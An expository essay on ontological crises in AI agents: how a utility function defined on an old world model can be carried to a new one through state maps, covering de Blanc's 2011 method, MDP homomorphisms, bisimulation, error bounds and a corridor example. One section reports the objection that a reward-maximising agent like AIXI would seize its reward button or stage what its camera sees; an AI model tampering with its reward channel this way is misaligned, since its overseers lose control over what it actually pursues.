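# Carrying a utility function to a new world model by mapping new states onto old ones

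## Utility functions on model states, and what a state map does

A decision-theoretic agent uses a world model to predict what each action will lead to, and a utility function to assign a number to every possible outcome. It takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. The outcomes are usually states of the world model. If the agent learns enough to replace this model with a better one, the new model may have quite different states, and the old utility function doesn't assign numbers to them.

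In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc calls this predicament an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean a world model. People can have such crises too. An example from the forum LessWrong is a believer who loses faith in God and whose goals, which came from the old view of life, stop making sense. For artificial agents, de Blanc suggests looking for a function that maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one, then assigning each new state the utility of the old state it maps to.

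### A model small enough to write down

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states, which the agent never sees directly. At each time step the agent takes an action, the world moves to some state, and the agent receives an observation. The action and the previous state determine the probability of each possible next state, and the current state alone determines the probability of each possible observation.

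A few tables of probabilities therefore describe the whole model. For a model with n states, each action x has an n × n transition matrix T^x, whose column for a given state lists the probabilities of the states that can follow it. A matrix A lists the probability of each observation in each state. The utility function U assigns a number to each state. O_0 is the old model, whose states U is defined on, and O_1 is the model the agent now believes. De Blanc treats the available actions and observations as fixed properties of the agent's body, so O_0 and O_1 share them.

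Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) use a more general object in *AI in a vat*, the transducer, in which the observation may also depend on the latest action. Their translations between models can relabel actions and observations as well as states. De Blanc's version is enough to study what happens to a utility function.

Suppose an agent wants a room to be warm. Its old model has two states, cold and warm, with U(cold) = 0 and U(warm) = 1. The agent can heat the room or wait, and it reads a thermometer that shows "high" or "low" and is right nine times out of ten.

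### When the atoms go missing

De Blanc's own example also concerns temperature. An agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping some region of space at a particular temperature. Its model defines temperature by the movement of atoms, so its utility function does too. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The agent can now predict the world better, but it can no longer use its utility function to rank possible futures.

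LessWrong's *ontology identification* describes what could go wrong if an agent kept its old model for valuing things. It imagines an agent that wants as much diamond as possible, counts diamond as carbon atoms with bonds to four other carbon atoms, and can only consider universes built from classical atoms. When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation open to it is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to maximise diamond in the imaginary universe around that computer. We would want it to decide instead that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, and keep pursuing diamond. The page calls this the utility rebinding problem and offers no formula for it.

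Some changes of model require revising only part of the utility function. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) splits a utility function over the variables of a causal graph into local terms, one for each variable given its direct effects. After an intervention on one variable, the agent needs to revise only the terms for that variable's direct causes. This works because the variables are the same before and after the change, which may not be true in an ontological crisis.

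Humans seem to have little trouble keeping their values when their model of physics changes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, suggest that this is because everything people value exists in high-level models, of tables and chairs and other people, so those values survive a revolution in our knowledge of quarks. An agent with a utility function over atoms lacks this protection.

### Why not value the percepts?

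The agent could attach utilities to its percepts, the sequence of observations it receives, instead of to states. De Blanc points out that the set of possible percept sequences stays the same however the agent revises its world model, so the crisis never arises. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent with more computing power than any real machine could have, takes this approach, weighing all computable environments and maximising the reward it receives through its input channel.

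De Blanc rejects this. He argues that an agent's builders care about what it does to the world, and that a reward signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may find easier to manipulate than to earn. Demski and Garrabrant make the same objection: if AIXI's programmers press a button whenever it does something they like, taking control of the button is an even better strategy than working out what the programmers want. Replacing the button with a camera doesn't help. In an example from LessWrong, an AIXI that wants to see pictures of diamonds can arrange for something to hold them in front of its webcam.

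Researchers are still developing the percept-based approach. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function on the history of actions and percepts. This gives the designer far more freedom, but I doubt it answers de Blanc's objection, since the utility still depends only on what the agent did and perceived. A warm room and a cold room with a rigged thermometer can produce the same history. To prefer the warm room, an agent needs a utility function on states, which brings the risk of an ontological crisis.

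### Giving new states old utilities

Suppose the agent with the room now learns that heat is the motion of particles. Its new model O_1 has three states: "slow", in which all the particles move slowly; "fast air", in which only the air particles move fast; and "fast throughout", in which the air and wall particles both move fast. U is not defined on any of these states.

A state map, written φ, fills the gap. Let φ send slow to cold, and both fast air and fast throughout to warm. The carried-over utility U∘φ means "apply φ, then look up U":

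| New state | Image under φ | Carried-over utility |
|---|---|---|
| slow | cold | 0 |
| fast air | warm | 1 |
| fast throughout | warm | 1 |

The agent can now plan in its new model and still pursue warmth. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues that when something we value turns out to consist of parts, we should by default value those parts, in that arrangement, as we valued the whole. It uses heat as an example. Anyone who thought a warm summer better than a cold winter should still think so after learning what heat is. The article acknowledges that consistency alone doesn't require this, since an agent that stopped valuing warmth would also be coherent.

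U∘φ always assigns the same utility to new states that φ maps to the same old state. Arbital gives the example of someone who had treated the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same thing. The default is to value both as before, but learning that they are physically different might be a good reason to care about only one of them, a change that composing U with φ can never produce.

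### Why the map runs backwards

The map has to send new states to old ones, even though the utilities are carried from old states to new ones. Mapping old states to new ones may seem more natural because we usually explain discoveries that way, as when we say that warmth *is* fast particles. LessWrong even describes de Blanc's method as mapping old ontologies into new ones, which matches the direction of the utilities but not that of the map.

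In the room example, a map from old states to new ones might send cold to slow and warm to fast air. No old state maps to fast throughout, so that state has no utility, and the agent cannot evaluate a room with warm walls. Such a map can just as easily give one new state two utilities. An agent might believe there are two rooms and assign utility 1 to being in one and 0 to being in the other. If it then learns that there is a single room with two doors, both old states map to the same new state, which receives both utilities.

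A function from new states to old ones can do neither of these things, since it gives every new state exactly one image. But it can leave an old state with no new state mapped to it. If the old model had a state in which the room is haunted, and the new model has no ghosts, the utility of the haunted room no longer affects the agent's planning, however high it was.

### Maps that hedge

Some new states don't fit any single old one. Add a fourth state to the new model, in which the particles move fast on one side of the room and slowly on the other. De Blanc allows for such cases by making φ stochastic: it sends a new state to a probability distribution over old states. The carried-over utility is then an average,

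(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(o, s) · U(o), with the sum over all old states o,

where φ(o, s) is the share of new state s that goes to o. If φ sends the half-heated room to warm with probability 0.6 and to cold with probability 0.4, its utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. A map without any hedging is the special case in which every share is 0 or 1.

The 0.6 measures how far such a room counts as warm, which is partly a question about values. It need not reflect any uncertainty, since the agent may know exactly which particles are moving. The diamond-maximiser faces the same kind of question with carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The preferred approach on LessWrong is to have the machine ask its programmers about such ambiguities rather than optimise for a probabilistic mixture of the candidate interpretations.

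### When a translation is exact

Nothing so far stops φ from being silly. A map that sent slow to warm and the other states to cold would also yield a utility for every state. What makes the sensible map sensible is that fast particles behave in the new model as warmth did in the old one. The exactness condition turns this into mathematics: acting and then translating must give the same result as translating and then acting, and the translated state must predict the same observations. In matrices, with φ as a table that has a row for each old state and a column for each new one,

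φT_1 = T_0φ for every action, and A_0φ = A_1.

A map that meets both conditions is an exact map, or homomorphism. De Blanc instead looks for a pair of maps that translate from one model to the other and back with as little error as possible.

Here are numbers for the three-state room:

| Current state | After heating | After waiting |
|---|---|---|
| cold (old model) | cold 0.2, warm 0.8 | cold 1 |
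| warm (old model) | warm 1 | cold 0.5, warm 0.5 |
| slow (new model) | slow 0.2, fast air 0.5, fast throughout 0.3 | slow 1 |
| fast air (new model) | fast air 0.4, fast throughout 0.6 | slow 0.5, fast air 0.5 |
| fast throughout (new model) | fast throughout 1 | slow 0.5, fast air 0.3, fast throughout 0.2 |

If the agent heats from the slow state, the new model gives probability 0.2 to slow and 0.8 to the two fast states together, which φ maps to 0.2 for cold and 0.8 for warm. Applying φ first gives the same result, because slow maps to cold, and heating a cold room in the old model also gives 0.2 for cold and 0.8 for warm. The other five cases agree too, and so do the thermometer readings if the new model predicts "high" with probability 0.9 in both fast states and 0.1 in the slow one. When the map is exact, any fixed sequence of actions has the same expected utility in both models, because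 φ can be applied before or after each transition with the same result. The agent's old plans therefore keep their ranking.

Suppose that better measurements show the walls giving their heat back. Waiting in the state fast throughout now leads to slow with probability only 0.1, and the room stays warm with probability 0.9. Translating first and then waiting still gives 0.5, so φ is no longer exact. No other map is exact either, because a map that sent a fast state even partly to cold would predict too many low thermometer readings. Yet φ still looks like the right translation, because a room with warm walls is warm and the old model was wrong only about how fast it cools.

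So we need a way to measure how far off a map is. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event. It ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0.4 for the two predictions about the waiting agent. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), is the average log-probability lost by predicting with Q when P is the true distribution. It is not symmetric. With natural logarithms, it is 0.37 if we treat the new model's prediction as the truth and 0.51 if we treat the old model's as the truth.

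### What to ask of a state map

Neither number determines what the agent should do. Suppose the agent has no heater and can only wait or take an action that keeps a warm room warm with probability 0.7 in both models. This action is better than waiting in the old model (0.7 against 0.5) but worse in the new model once the walls are warm (0.7 against 0.9). For the next step, an agent that replans with U∘φ will wait, and an agent that keeps its old plan loses 0.2 of expected utility. If the action's probability were 0.3 instead, waiting would be better in both models, so the same error in the map would not change the agent's choice.

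So we can't assume that an exact map exists, even for a room with a thermometer. If one does exist, it may not be unique. Suppose an agent values a red light at 1 and a green light at 0, its only action swaps them, and its only sensor is a colour-blind camera. If its new model also has two states that the action swaps, there are two exact maps that send each new state to a single old state, and one of them makes the agent pursue green. Every blend of the two is also exact, and an equal blend leaves the agent indifferent between the lights. When the best available map is only approximate, we also need to know how much error the agent can tolerate before it starts choosing badly.

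The test in each case, as in Arbital's warm summer example, is whether the agent still ranks its old options as it did before. A reversal isn't necessarily a fault if the agent has learned something relevant, as the agent with the warm walls had about walls. The agent that now pursues green has learned nothing about lights that would justify the switch.

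## Exact and approximate state maps before 2011

Mathematicians were mapping detailed models onto coarser ones fifty years before de Blanc's paper, but they did it to make models smaller. In *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Dean and Givan (1997) relate their method to two ideas from the 1960s. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell called a Markov chain (a process that moves at random from state to state) lumpable if its states can be sorted into groups so that the probability of moving to each group depends only on the current group. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns studied a similar property of finite automata, machines that change state as they read symbols.

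Dean and Givan applied these ideas to Markov decision processes, or MDPs, the standard models of planning under uncertainty. Like de Blanc's models, an MDP has states, actions and transition probabilities. But the agent sees which state it is in, and each action earns it a reward that depends on the state. It tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now.

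### Shrinking a model by splitting blocks

For example, an agent might control a staircase light on a three-minute timer. It can press the button or wait a minute, and it earns a reward of 1 for each minute the light is on. Its model has five states: dark, one minute left, two minutes left, and two states with three minutes left. The last two differ only in whether the button closed a left or a right contact, which happens at random and does not affect anything later.

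Dean and Givan's algorithm, partition refinement, starts by merging as many states as it can and then separates those that behave differently.

1. Group the states by reward. This gives two blocks, {dark} and {one, two, three-left, three-right}.
2. Look for a block whose states have different probabilities of moving into some other block or of staying in their own. Waiting takes "one" into the dark, while the other lit states stay lit. Split off "one".
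3. Waiting now takes "two" into the block {one}, but the three-minute states stay in the block {two, three-left, three-right}. Split off "two".
4. Waiting takes both three-minute states to "two", and pressing takes every state into the block of three-minute states. There is nothing left to split.

The reduced model has four states. It leaves out the contacts and keeps the minutes, even though the reward depends only on whether the light is on.

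Dean and Givan prove that every starting partition has exactly one coarsest refinement that passes the test in step 2, and that the algorithm always finds it. They also prove that the best plan for the reduced model is a best plan for the original. The number of splits grows only in proportion to the number of blocks in the final partition. Large models are harder because they have too many states to list one by one. When logical formulas over many variables describe the blocks, finding the coarsest partition is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

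Two states that end up in the same block are bisimilar, meaning that each action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) reports that Givan, Dean and Greig compared several notions of state equivalence in 2003 and found this one the most appropriate.

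### Which model has the reward

Ravindran and Barto (2004), in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, describe the same reduction as a map. Their homomorphism consists of a function f from detailed states to coarse ones and, for each detailed state s, a function g_s that relabels the actions. It has to satisfy two conditions:

P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)) = Σ P(s, a, s″), with the sum over all s″ that f sends to f(s′),

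R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a).

Under the first condition, the coarse model's probability of moving from one state to another equals the total probability that the detailed model moves from any state that maps to the first into states that map to the second. If actions are not relabelled, this is the condition φT_1 = T_0φ for a deterministic map. Relabelling actions lets Ravindran and Barto merge mirror-image states. For example, on a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal, going east from one square can be equivalent to going north from its reflection. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025), a later paper on planning at several levels of detail, proves that every abstraction that comes from a homomorphism or a stochastic bisimulation also meets the paper's own, weaker conditions.

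In all this work the detailed model has the reward, and the researcher constructs the coarse model to suit it. An agent in an ontological crisis already has both models, and its utility function is defined on the old one. *Categorical semantics of compositional reinforcement learning* (Bakirtzis, Savvas and Topcu, 2022) requires maps between MDPs to respect the transitions, then adds a separate condition for rewards, R_1 = R_2∘g. De Blanc therefore uses an equation of this form to define the carried-over utility, rather than as a condition to check.

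The agent also cannot start partition refinement from the rewards in its new model, because there are none. It has to start from the observations. Dean and Givan's algorithm always returns a result, even if it is only the original model with every state in its own block, but there may be no exact map between two models that the agent did not design. Ravindran and Barto also require every coarse state to be the image of some detailed one. A state map for utilities can't require this, because the agent's old model may contain states, such as a room being haunted, that match nothing in the new one.

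### When an exact map exists

We can look for an exact map by listing the states of both models together and refining a partition of that list. In the room example, we first group the states by thermometer reading, which gives the blocks {cold, slow} and {warm, fast air, fast throughout}. Heating moves both cold and slow into the second block with probability 0.8, and waiting keeps each state in the second block there with probability 0.5. No block needs splitting, so each new state maps to the one old state in its block.

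If the walls give their heat back, waiting keeps "fast throughout" in the warm block with probability 0.9, so we split it off into its own block. Heating a room with fast air now leads to that new block with probability 0.6, whereas heating a warm room in the old model only ever leads to "warm", so we split "fast air" from "warm". We then split "slow" from "cold", because heating takes them to different blocks. One wrong number about walls has separated every new state from every old one, and a change from 0.5 to 0.501 would have done the same.

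This test finds only maps that send each new state to a single old state. To include maps that send a new state to a probability distribution over old states, we can use a linear program, because φT_1 = T_0φ and A_0φ = A_1 are linear equations in the entries of φ. The program will either find an exact map or show that none exists, and solving it is routine even for large tables.

We can now prove that an exact map preserves the expected utility of any fixed sequence of actions. Write b_1 for the agent's current beliefs as a column of probabilities over new states, and b_0 for its beliefs over old states, and suppose that they match, so that b_0 = φb_1. If the agent takes action x and then action y, the new model's prediction is T_1^y T_1^x b_1. Translating it gives

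φT_1^y T_1^x b_1 = T_0^y φT_1^x b_1 = T_0^y T_0^x φb_1 = T_0^y T_0^x b_0.

Each step moves φ past one transition, so the same argument works for any number of actions. The last expression is the old model's prediction, and applying U to it gives the old expected utility. Applying U to the left-hand side gives the carried-over utility of the new prediction, so the two utilities are equal.

The same equation implies that an exact map exists only if the old model, starting from the translated beliefs, predicted its own states correctly. Because A_0φ = A_1, the old model must also have given the right probability to each reading at each step. So an exact map requires an old model that was right but left things out. If the agent gave up its old model because that model could not have predicted the readings correctly from any beliefs about the old states, no exact map exists. For this reason, there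 is none in de Blanc's own test case, a corridor that turns out to be longer than the agent thought.

Two models can make the same predictions even when no exact map exists from the new model's states to the old one's. Suppose that in the old model lifting a cup tosses the coin underneath, and in the new model the coin is already lying there, heads or tails with equal probability. Both models predict the same observations. But the new state "heads under the cup" leads to heads with certainty, and no old state in which the cup covers the coin does that, so there is no exact map. There is an exact map from the old states to the new ones, which sends "not yet tossed" to an equal mixture of "heads under the cup" and "tails under the cup". Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009), in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, compare bisimulation with the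 requirement that two states give the same probabilities to every sequence of observations. They find that the relation between the two depends on how much the agent can observe, and in what way.

The proof covers fixed sequences of actions. Plans that react to observations are guaranteed to keep their value only if the map sends each new state to a single old state. For example, suppose the agent that values a red light at 1 and a green light at 0 has a camera that detects colour. It then learns that there is no light and that the camera produces random colours. The new model has a single state, which φ maps to red and green with equal probability. This map meets both conditions for exactness, and every fixed sequence of actions is worth 0.5 in both models. But the plan "swap the lights if you see green" was worth 1 in the old model and is worth 0.5 in the new one, because the camera no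 longer provides any information.

### Four exact maps for one ring

Imagine a ring of four cells, numbered clockwise, that all look the same to the agent. It can step clockwise or press a button, which does nothing in the old model. U is 1 in cell 1 and 0 in the others. The new model adds a lamp that the agent cannot see, and the button switches it on and off. This gives eight new states, one for each combination of cell and lamp setting.

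The obvious map, which ignores the lamp and sends each cell to itself, is exact. So is the map that ignores the lamp and sends cell 1 to cell 2, cell 2 to cell 3, and so on around the ring. Stepping and then translating gives the same result as translating and then stepping, the button doesn't affect the translated state, and the readings are the same everywhere. The other two rotations are exact for the same reasons. Under rotations by zero, one, two and three cells, the goal "be in cell 1" becomes "be in cell 1", "be in cell 4", "be in cell 3" and "be in cell 2" respectively.

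The rotations are automorphisms of the old model, relabellings of its states that leave the transitions and observations unchanged. If we write an automorphism as a matrix σ, then σT_0 = T_0σ and A_0σ = A_0. For any exact map φ this gives

(σφ)T_1 = σT_0φ = T_0(σφ) and A_0(σφ) = A_0φ = A_1,

so σφ is exact too. Any symmetry of the old model therefore produces further exact maps from the first one. They do no harm if U has the same symmetry. An agent that wanted to be in the ring, and didn't care where, would get the same carried-over utility from all four.

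The four maps give different results, even though each preserves the expected utility of every plan, because each translates the agent's current beliefs differently. If the agent thinks it is in cell 1 of the new model, one map translates this as cell 1 of the old model and another as cell 2, so the same plans have different prospects.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. The four rotations are structurally indistinguishable, so no such rule can select one of them. If the rule must return a single exact map, it has to return the equal blend of all four. Every new state then has a utility of 1/4, so the agent has no reason to move to one state rather than another.

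### What singles out one map

One remedy is to tell the agent which old state o corresponds to its present state s in the new model. If both models are deterministic, so that each action has only one possible result, an exact map must send the state that follows s to the state that follows o for every action, and likewise for later states. This determines the whole map if the agent can get from s to every other new state. *A Coalgebraic View on Reachability* (2019), which studies automata and graphs in a common framework, calls a deterministic automaton reachable if its initial state leads to every other state in finitely many steps.

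In the ring, an agent that remembers being in cell 1 and knows where it is in the new model can map the new states onto the old ones. But that memory comes from outside the two models' transitions and observations, so one state still has to be translated by other means.

This remedy can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose in the old model a machine drops a red or a green ball into a sealed box, each with probability 0.5. In the new model it drops one of two chemically different balls, again with probability 0.5 each, and the model doesn't include colour. The agent can match the starting states perfectly and still not know which ball corresponds to the red one.

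Observations provide the other remedy. An exact map that sends each new state to a single old state must preserve the probabilities of every future sequence of observations, whatever the agent does. If no two old states agree on all of these probabilities, each new state has only one possible image. In the ring, a visible mark in cell 1 would be enough. The agent sees the mark immediately from cell 1, after one step from cell 4, two from cell 3 and three from cell 2, so only one rotation remains possible. *Well-Pointed Coalgebras* (2013) contains a general version of this result, which is that at most one exact map exists between two models that cannot be reduced any further.

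This remedy is also weaker when a new state can be mapped to a blend of old states. Suppose the old model has three states that never change, hot, mild and cold, in which a thermometer reads "high" with probability 1, 0.5 and 0. We can map a new state in which it reads "high" with probability 0.5 either to mild or to an equal blend of hot and cold, and both maps meet the conditions for exactness. If the agent likes only mild weather, the first map gives the new state a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 0. To restore uniqueness, we would have to require that no two different blends of old states lead to the same predictions.

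If an agent's utility function depends only on its future observations, all exact maps that don't hedge give the same carried-over utility, because they all preserve those observations. They can give different utilities when the utility function distinguishes states that the agent could never tell apart. For example, an agent might care about a plant on a distant planet, which it will never observe. In the old model, the plant dies with probability 0.1 at each step and then stays dead. The new model describes the plant's cells in detail. A map that sends every new state to "dead" is exact, because dead plants stay dead in the old model whatever the agent does, and no observation can contradict the map. Under this map, the carried-over utility is the same whether the plant is alive or dead, so the agent no longer cares about the plant.

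De Blanc assigned utilities to states so that agents could care about more than their percepts. But the further a goal is from anything the agent will ever perceive, the less the old and new models determine how to translate it.

### How errors add up

Most agents that change their model will have to use an approximate map. Ravindran and Barto build an approximate coarse model by averaging. In one of their examples, an agent has to reach the centre of an area with four nearly symmetric quadrants, which they fold into one. Because the quadrants differ in a few places, the agent can get into one region of the folded model with probability 1/2 and into another with probability 3/4. An agent in an ontological crisis cannot adjust its old model in this way and can only choose φ.

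Approximation also brings back the problem of uniqueness. *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (Dean, Givan and Leach, 1997) allows a block to contain states whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by up to ε. If ε is 0.05 and three states move to some block with probabilities 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, the middle state can be grouped with either of the others, but not with both. According to Ravindran and Barto, later work on this approach concluded that there is usually no unique reduced model, and that one can choose between equally good models only by a rule of thumb.

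We can still work out how much error an approximate map might introduce. Suppose that, for every action and every new state, acting and then translating gives a distribution within total variation distance ε of the one given by translating and then acting. Assume again that the starting beliefs match. Let p_k be the new model's prediction after k steps, and q_k the old model's. After one more action, we have to compare φT_1p_k with T_0q_k, which we can do by comparing each with T_0φp_k.

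- The distance from φT_1p_k to T_0φp_k is at most ε, because it is at most the average of the errors at individual new states, and none of these exceeds ε.
- The distance from T_0φp_k to T_0q_k is at most the distance from φp_k to q_k, because applying the same transition to two distributions never moves them further apart.

Each step therefore adds at most ε, and after k steps the distance is at most kε. Two distributions at distance d can differ in expected utility by at most d times the range of U (its highest value minus its lowest). So the expected utility of any fixed sequence of k actions changes by at most kε times the range of U.

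In the room with warm walls, ε is 0.4 and the range of U is 1. Suppose the agent starts in the state "fast throughout" and waits. After one step, the two models' probabilities of warmth differ by 0.4, which equals the bound. After two steps, the probability is 0.25 in the old model and at most 0.81 in the new one, so they differ by at most 0.56, below the bound of 0.8. After three steps, the bound is 1.2, which is uninformative because expected utilities cannot differ by more than 1.

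When we compare two plans, the error could raise the value of one and lower the value of the other. The ranking is therefore certain to stay the same in the new model if the better plan led by more than 2kε times the range of U in the old model. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. The agent without a heater compared waiting with an action that keeps a warm room warm with probability 0.3. Waiting led by only 0.2 in the old model, much less than the 0.8 that guarantees the ranking, but it still led in the new model.

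### Published bounds

Ravindran and Barto prove a bound for agents that collect rewards at every step. They adapt it from work that Ward Whitt published in 1978. Let K_r be the largest error in a reward, K_p the largest error in the transition probabilities, with the absolute differences summed over all the blocks the agent might move into, and δ the range of rewards in the coarse model. An agent that works out the best plan in the coarse model and follows it in the detailed one loses at most

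(2 / (1 − γ)) · (K_r + (γ / (1 − γ)) · δ · K_p/2).

For a carried-over utility, K_r is zero by definition, and K_p/2 is the total variation error ε. The bound then becomes 2γεδ/(1 − γ)². We get the same expression if we discount the kε bound, sum it over all future steps, and double it because the error may affect two plans.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most 1.8 out of a possible total of 10. If it discounts the future less, with γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 198 but the possible total rises only to 100, so an error of one per cent per step makes the guarantee useless. Ravindran and Barto add that without discounting the error can be unbounded.

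Ravindran and Barto define an approximate homomorphism so broadly that one exists from any MDP to any other. We therefore learn nothing from a proof that such a map exists unless we also know how large its errors are. But the loss can be zero even when the errors are large, because the agent only has to identify the best action in each state. Ravindran and Barto saw this in several experiments.

The choice of error measure also matters. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, recommend summing the differences between probabilities, which gives twice the total variation distance, instead of taking the largest single difference. Suppose one model spreads its prediction evenly over 100 states and another over only 50 of them. No single probability differs by more than 0.01, but the total variation distance is 0.5. Even-Dar and Mansour also prove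 that finding the smallest model within a given error of the original is NP-hard. An agent that already has both models has an easier problem, because it can use linear programming to find the φ with the smallest total variation error, just as it could to look for an exact one.

Total variation has its own weakness, because it ignores how large a mistake is. Suppose an agent's old model has one state for each degree of temperature. If the old model predicts 20 degrees and the new model predicts 21, the total variation distance is 1, the same as if the new model had predicted 80.

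Ferns and colleagues avoid this with the Kantorovich metric, which measures the cheapest way of turning one distribution into another when moving probability between two states costs more the further apart they are. To decide how far apart two states are, they use the definition

d(s, s′) = max over actions of [ c_R · (difference in rewards) + c_T · (Kantorovich distance between the next states) ],

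where c_R and c_T are weights, which can be 1 − γ and γ. The Kantorovich distance on the right depends on d itself, so they start with all distances at zero and apply the formula repeatedly until the numbers settle. The result is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and small changes in the probabilities change it only a little. With these weights, the best achievable values of two states differ by at most d/(1 − γ).

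Ferns and colleagues tested two such metrics on a 5 × 5 grid, merging states that were within a chosen distance of each other. When γ was high, the metric based on total variation went abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them as they raised that distance. It was also 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute than the other. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008) later defined a metric that allows for relabelled actions, as Ravindran and Barto's homomorphisms do, and proved a tighter bound on the difference in value.

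All these distances depend on rewards, which the new states don't have until φ supplies them. An agent could therefore use d to check a map it had already chosen, by measuring the distance from each new state to its image. To choose the map, it would have to rely on observations, and small differences between them can then determine which map it chooses. Suppose the mark in cell 1 of the ring is so faint that the sensor reports it with probability 0.51 there and 0.50 everywhere else. If the new model makes a slight correction and assigns the 0.51 to cell 3 instead, the map that leaves each cell where it was has an error of 0.01, while the rotation that sends cell 3 to cell 1 has no error. An agent that minimises the error will choose the rotation and therefore go to the opposite side of the ring.

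## De Blanc's method of 2011 and the corridor example

Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits de Blanc with first defining the problem of translating an agent's goals into a new model. De Blanc also proposed solving it by searching for the φ that comes closest to a perfect match between the two models, and he tried this on an example small enough to check by hand.

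De Blanc imagines that a programmer writes a model that people can understand and assigns a utility to each of its states. The agent might later believe any of a large family of other models. Before the agent starts running, an automatic procedure translates the utilities into all of these models, so the agent always has a complete utility function. The paper deals with the simplest case, with one old model O_0 and one new model O_1.

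### Three requirements and a second map

De Blanc wants φ to meet three requirements:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and not on how anyone has labelled their states.
2. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, which is a one-to-one matching of states that preserves all transitions and observations.
3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

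De Blanc includes the second requirement as a special case of the third, although an agent has no reason to replace a model with an isomorphic one. He thinks the third will matter in practice because both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other.

An isomorphism has an inverse, so de Blanc looks for a second map, from old states to new ones. He "fancifully" calls it φ^-1, although it need not be a true inverse. He then adjusts both maps until each model can simulate the other as well as possible. To simulate the new model with the old one, we translate a new state with φ, apply the old model's transition for some action, and translate the result back with φ^-1. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly, so φ^-1T_0^xφ should be close to T_1^x for every action x. In the other direction, φT_1^xφ^-1 should be close to T_0^x.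 *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also maps states to a smaller model and back, but calculates the return map directly as a pseudo-inverse, a standard substitute for the inverse of a matrix that has none.

The maps should also preserve what the agent expects to observe. A_0φ should be close to A_1, and A_1φ^-1 should be close to A_0.

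To measure closeness, de Blanc takes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between each column of one matrix and the same column of the other, and adds these up. If D(P‖Q) stands for this sum, the two maps should minimise

Σ D(T_1^x ‖ φ^-1T_0^xφ) + D(A_1 ‖ A_0φ) + Σ D(T_0^x ‖ φT_1^xφ^-1) + D(A_0 ‖ A_1φ^-1),

where both sums run over all actions x. The models' own matrices always come first, as the "true" distributions, and the translated ones come second, as approximations.

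In the formula printed in the paper, the second term instead compares A_1 with φ^-1A_0φ, and the last compares A_0 with φA_1φ^-1. These products are undefined in general. A_0φ has a row for each observation, but φ^-1 can only translate tables with a row for each old state. The corridor example below has three observations and four old states, so the multiplication fails. The paper's text describes the terms given here, which are almost certainly what de Blanc intended.

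### What the second map adds

An exact map doesn't always bring this total to zero. In the original three-state room, where the walls don't give their heat back, the exact map sends both "fast air" and "fast throughout" to "warm". φ^-1 then has to send "warm" back to some mixture of the two fast states, which behave differently when the agent heats the room or waits. The best mixture is about 45 per cent "fast air" and gives a total of 1.07.

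All of that 1.07 comes from simulating the new model with the old one. The old model contains no information about walls, so it can't reproduce the new model's predictions about them. This isn't a fault in φ, and the carried-over utility U∘φ doesn't use φ^-1. An agent that judged its translation by the total would therefore count its own learning as an error. The third requirement has the same weakness, because an isomorphism needs equal numbers of states, and a model that adds detail may have far more states than the one it replaces.

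But the second map also rules out some bad translations, such as the equal blend that made the agent with the colour-blind camera indifferent between the red and green lights. By de Blanc's measure, each of the two unblended maps scores 0, while the blend scores at least 4 ln 2 (about 2.77), because mapping a state to the old model through the blend loses all information about which light is on.

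The two unblended maps remain tied, as they must when the old model has an automorphism. A search that starts from random values will therefore end at one or the other by chance. The agent may pursue red or green depending on those values, which violates the first requirement.

### The corridor

De Blanc's agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past either end, it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere.

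The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. Before calculating a translation, de Blanc says what he would expect of a good one. He finds it most plausible that the agent should still stand at the right end. "Stretching plausibility a bit", it might stand one step short of that end, since the corridor is longer than it thought. He finds any other answer counterintuitive.

No exact map exists here, even if φ can map a new cell to a probability distribution over old cells. To prove this, suppose φ were exact.

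- In new cell 1, the agent is certain to see the left end. Old cell 1 is the only old cell where it can see that, so φ must send new cell 1 entirely to old cell 1.
- Moving right takes the agent from new cell 1 to new cell 2, and from old cell 1 to old cell 2. Acting and then translating has to agree with translating and then acting, so φ must send new cell 2 to old cell 2.
- By the same argument, φ must send new cell 3 to old cell 3, and new cell 4 to old cell 4.
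- In old cell 4 the agent sees the right end, but in new cell 4 it sees neither end. φ therefore doesn't preserve observations, which contradicts the assumption.

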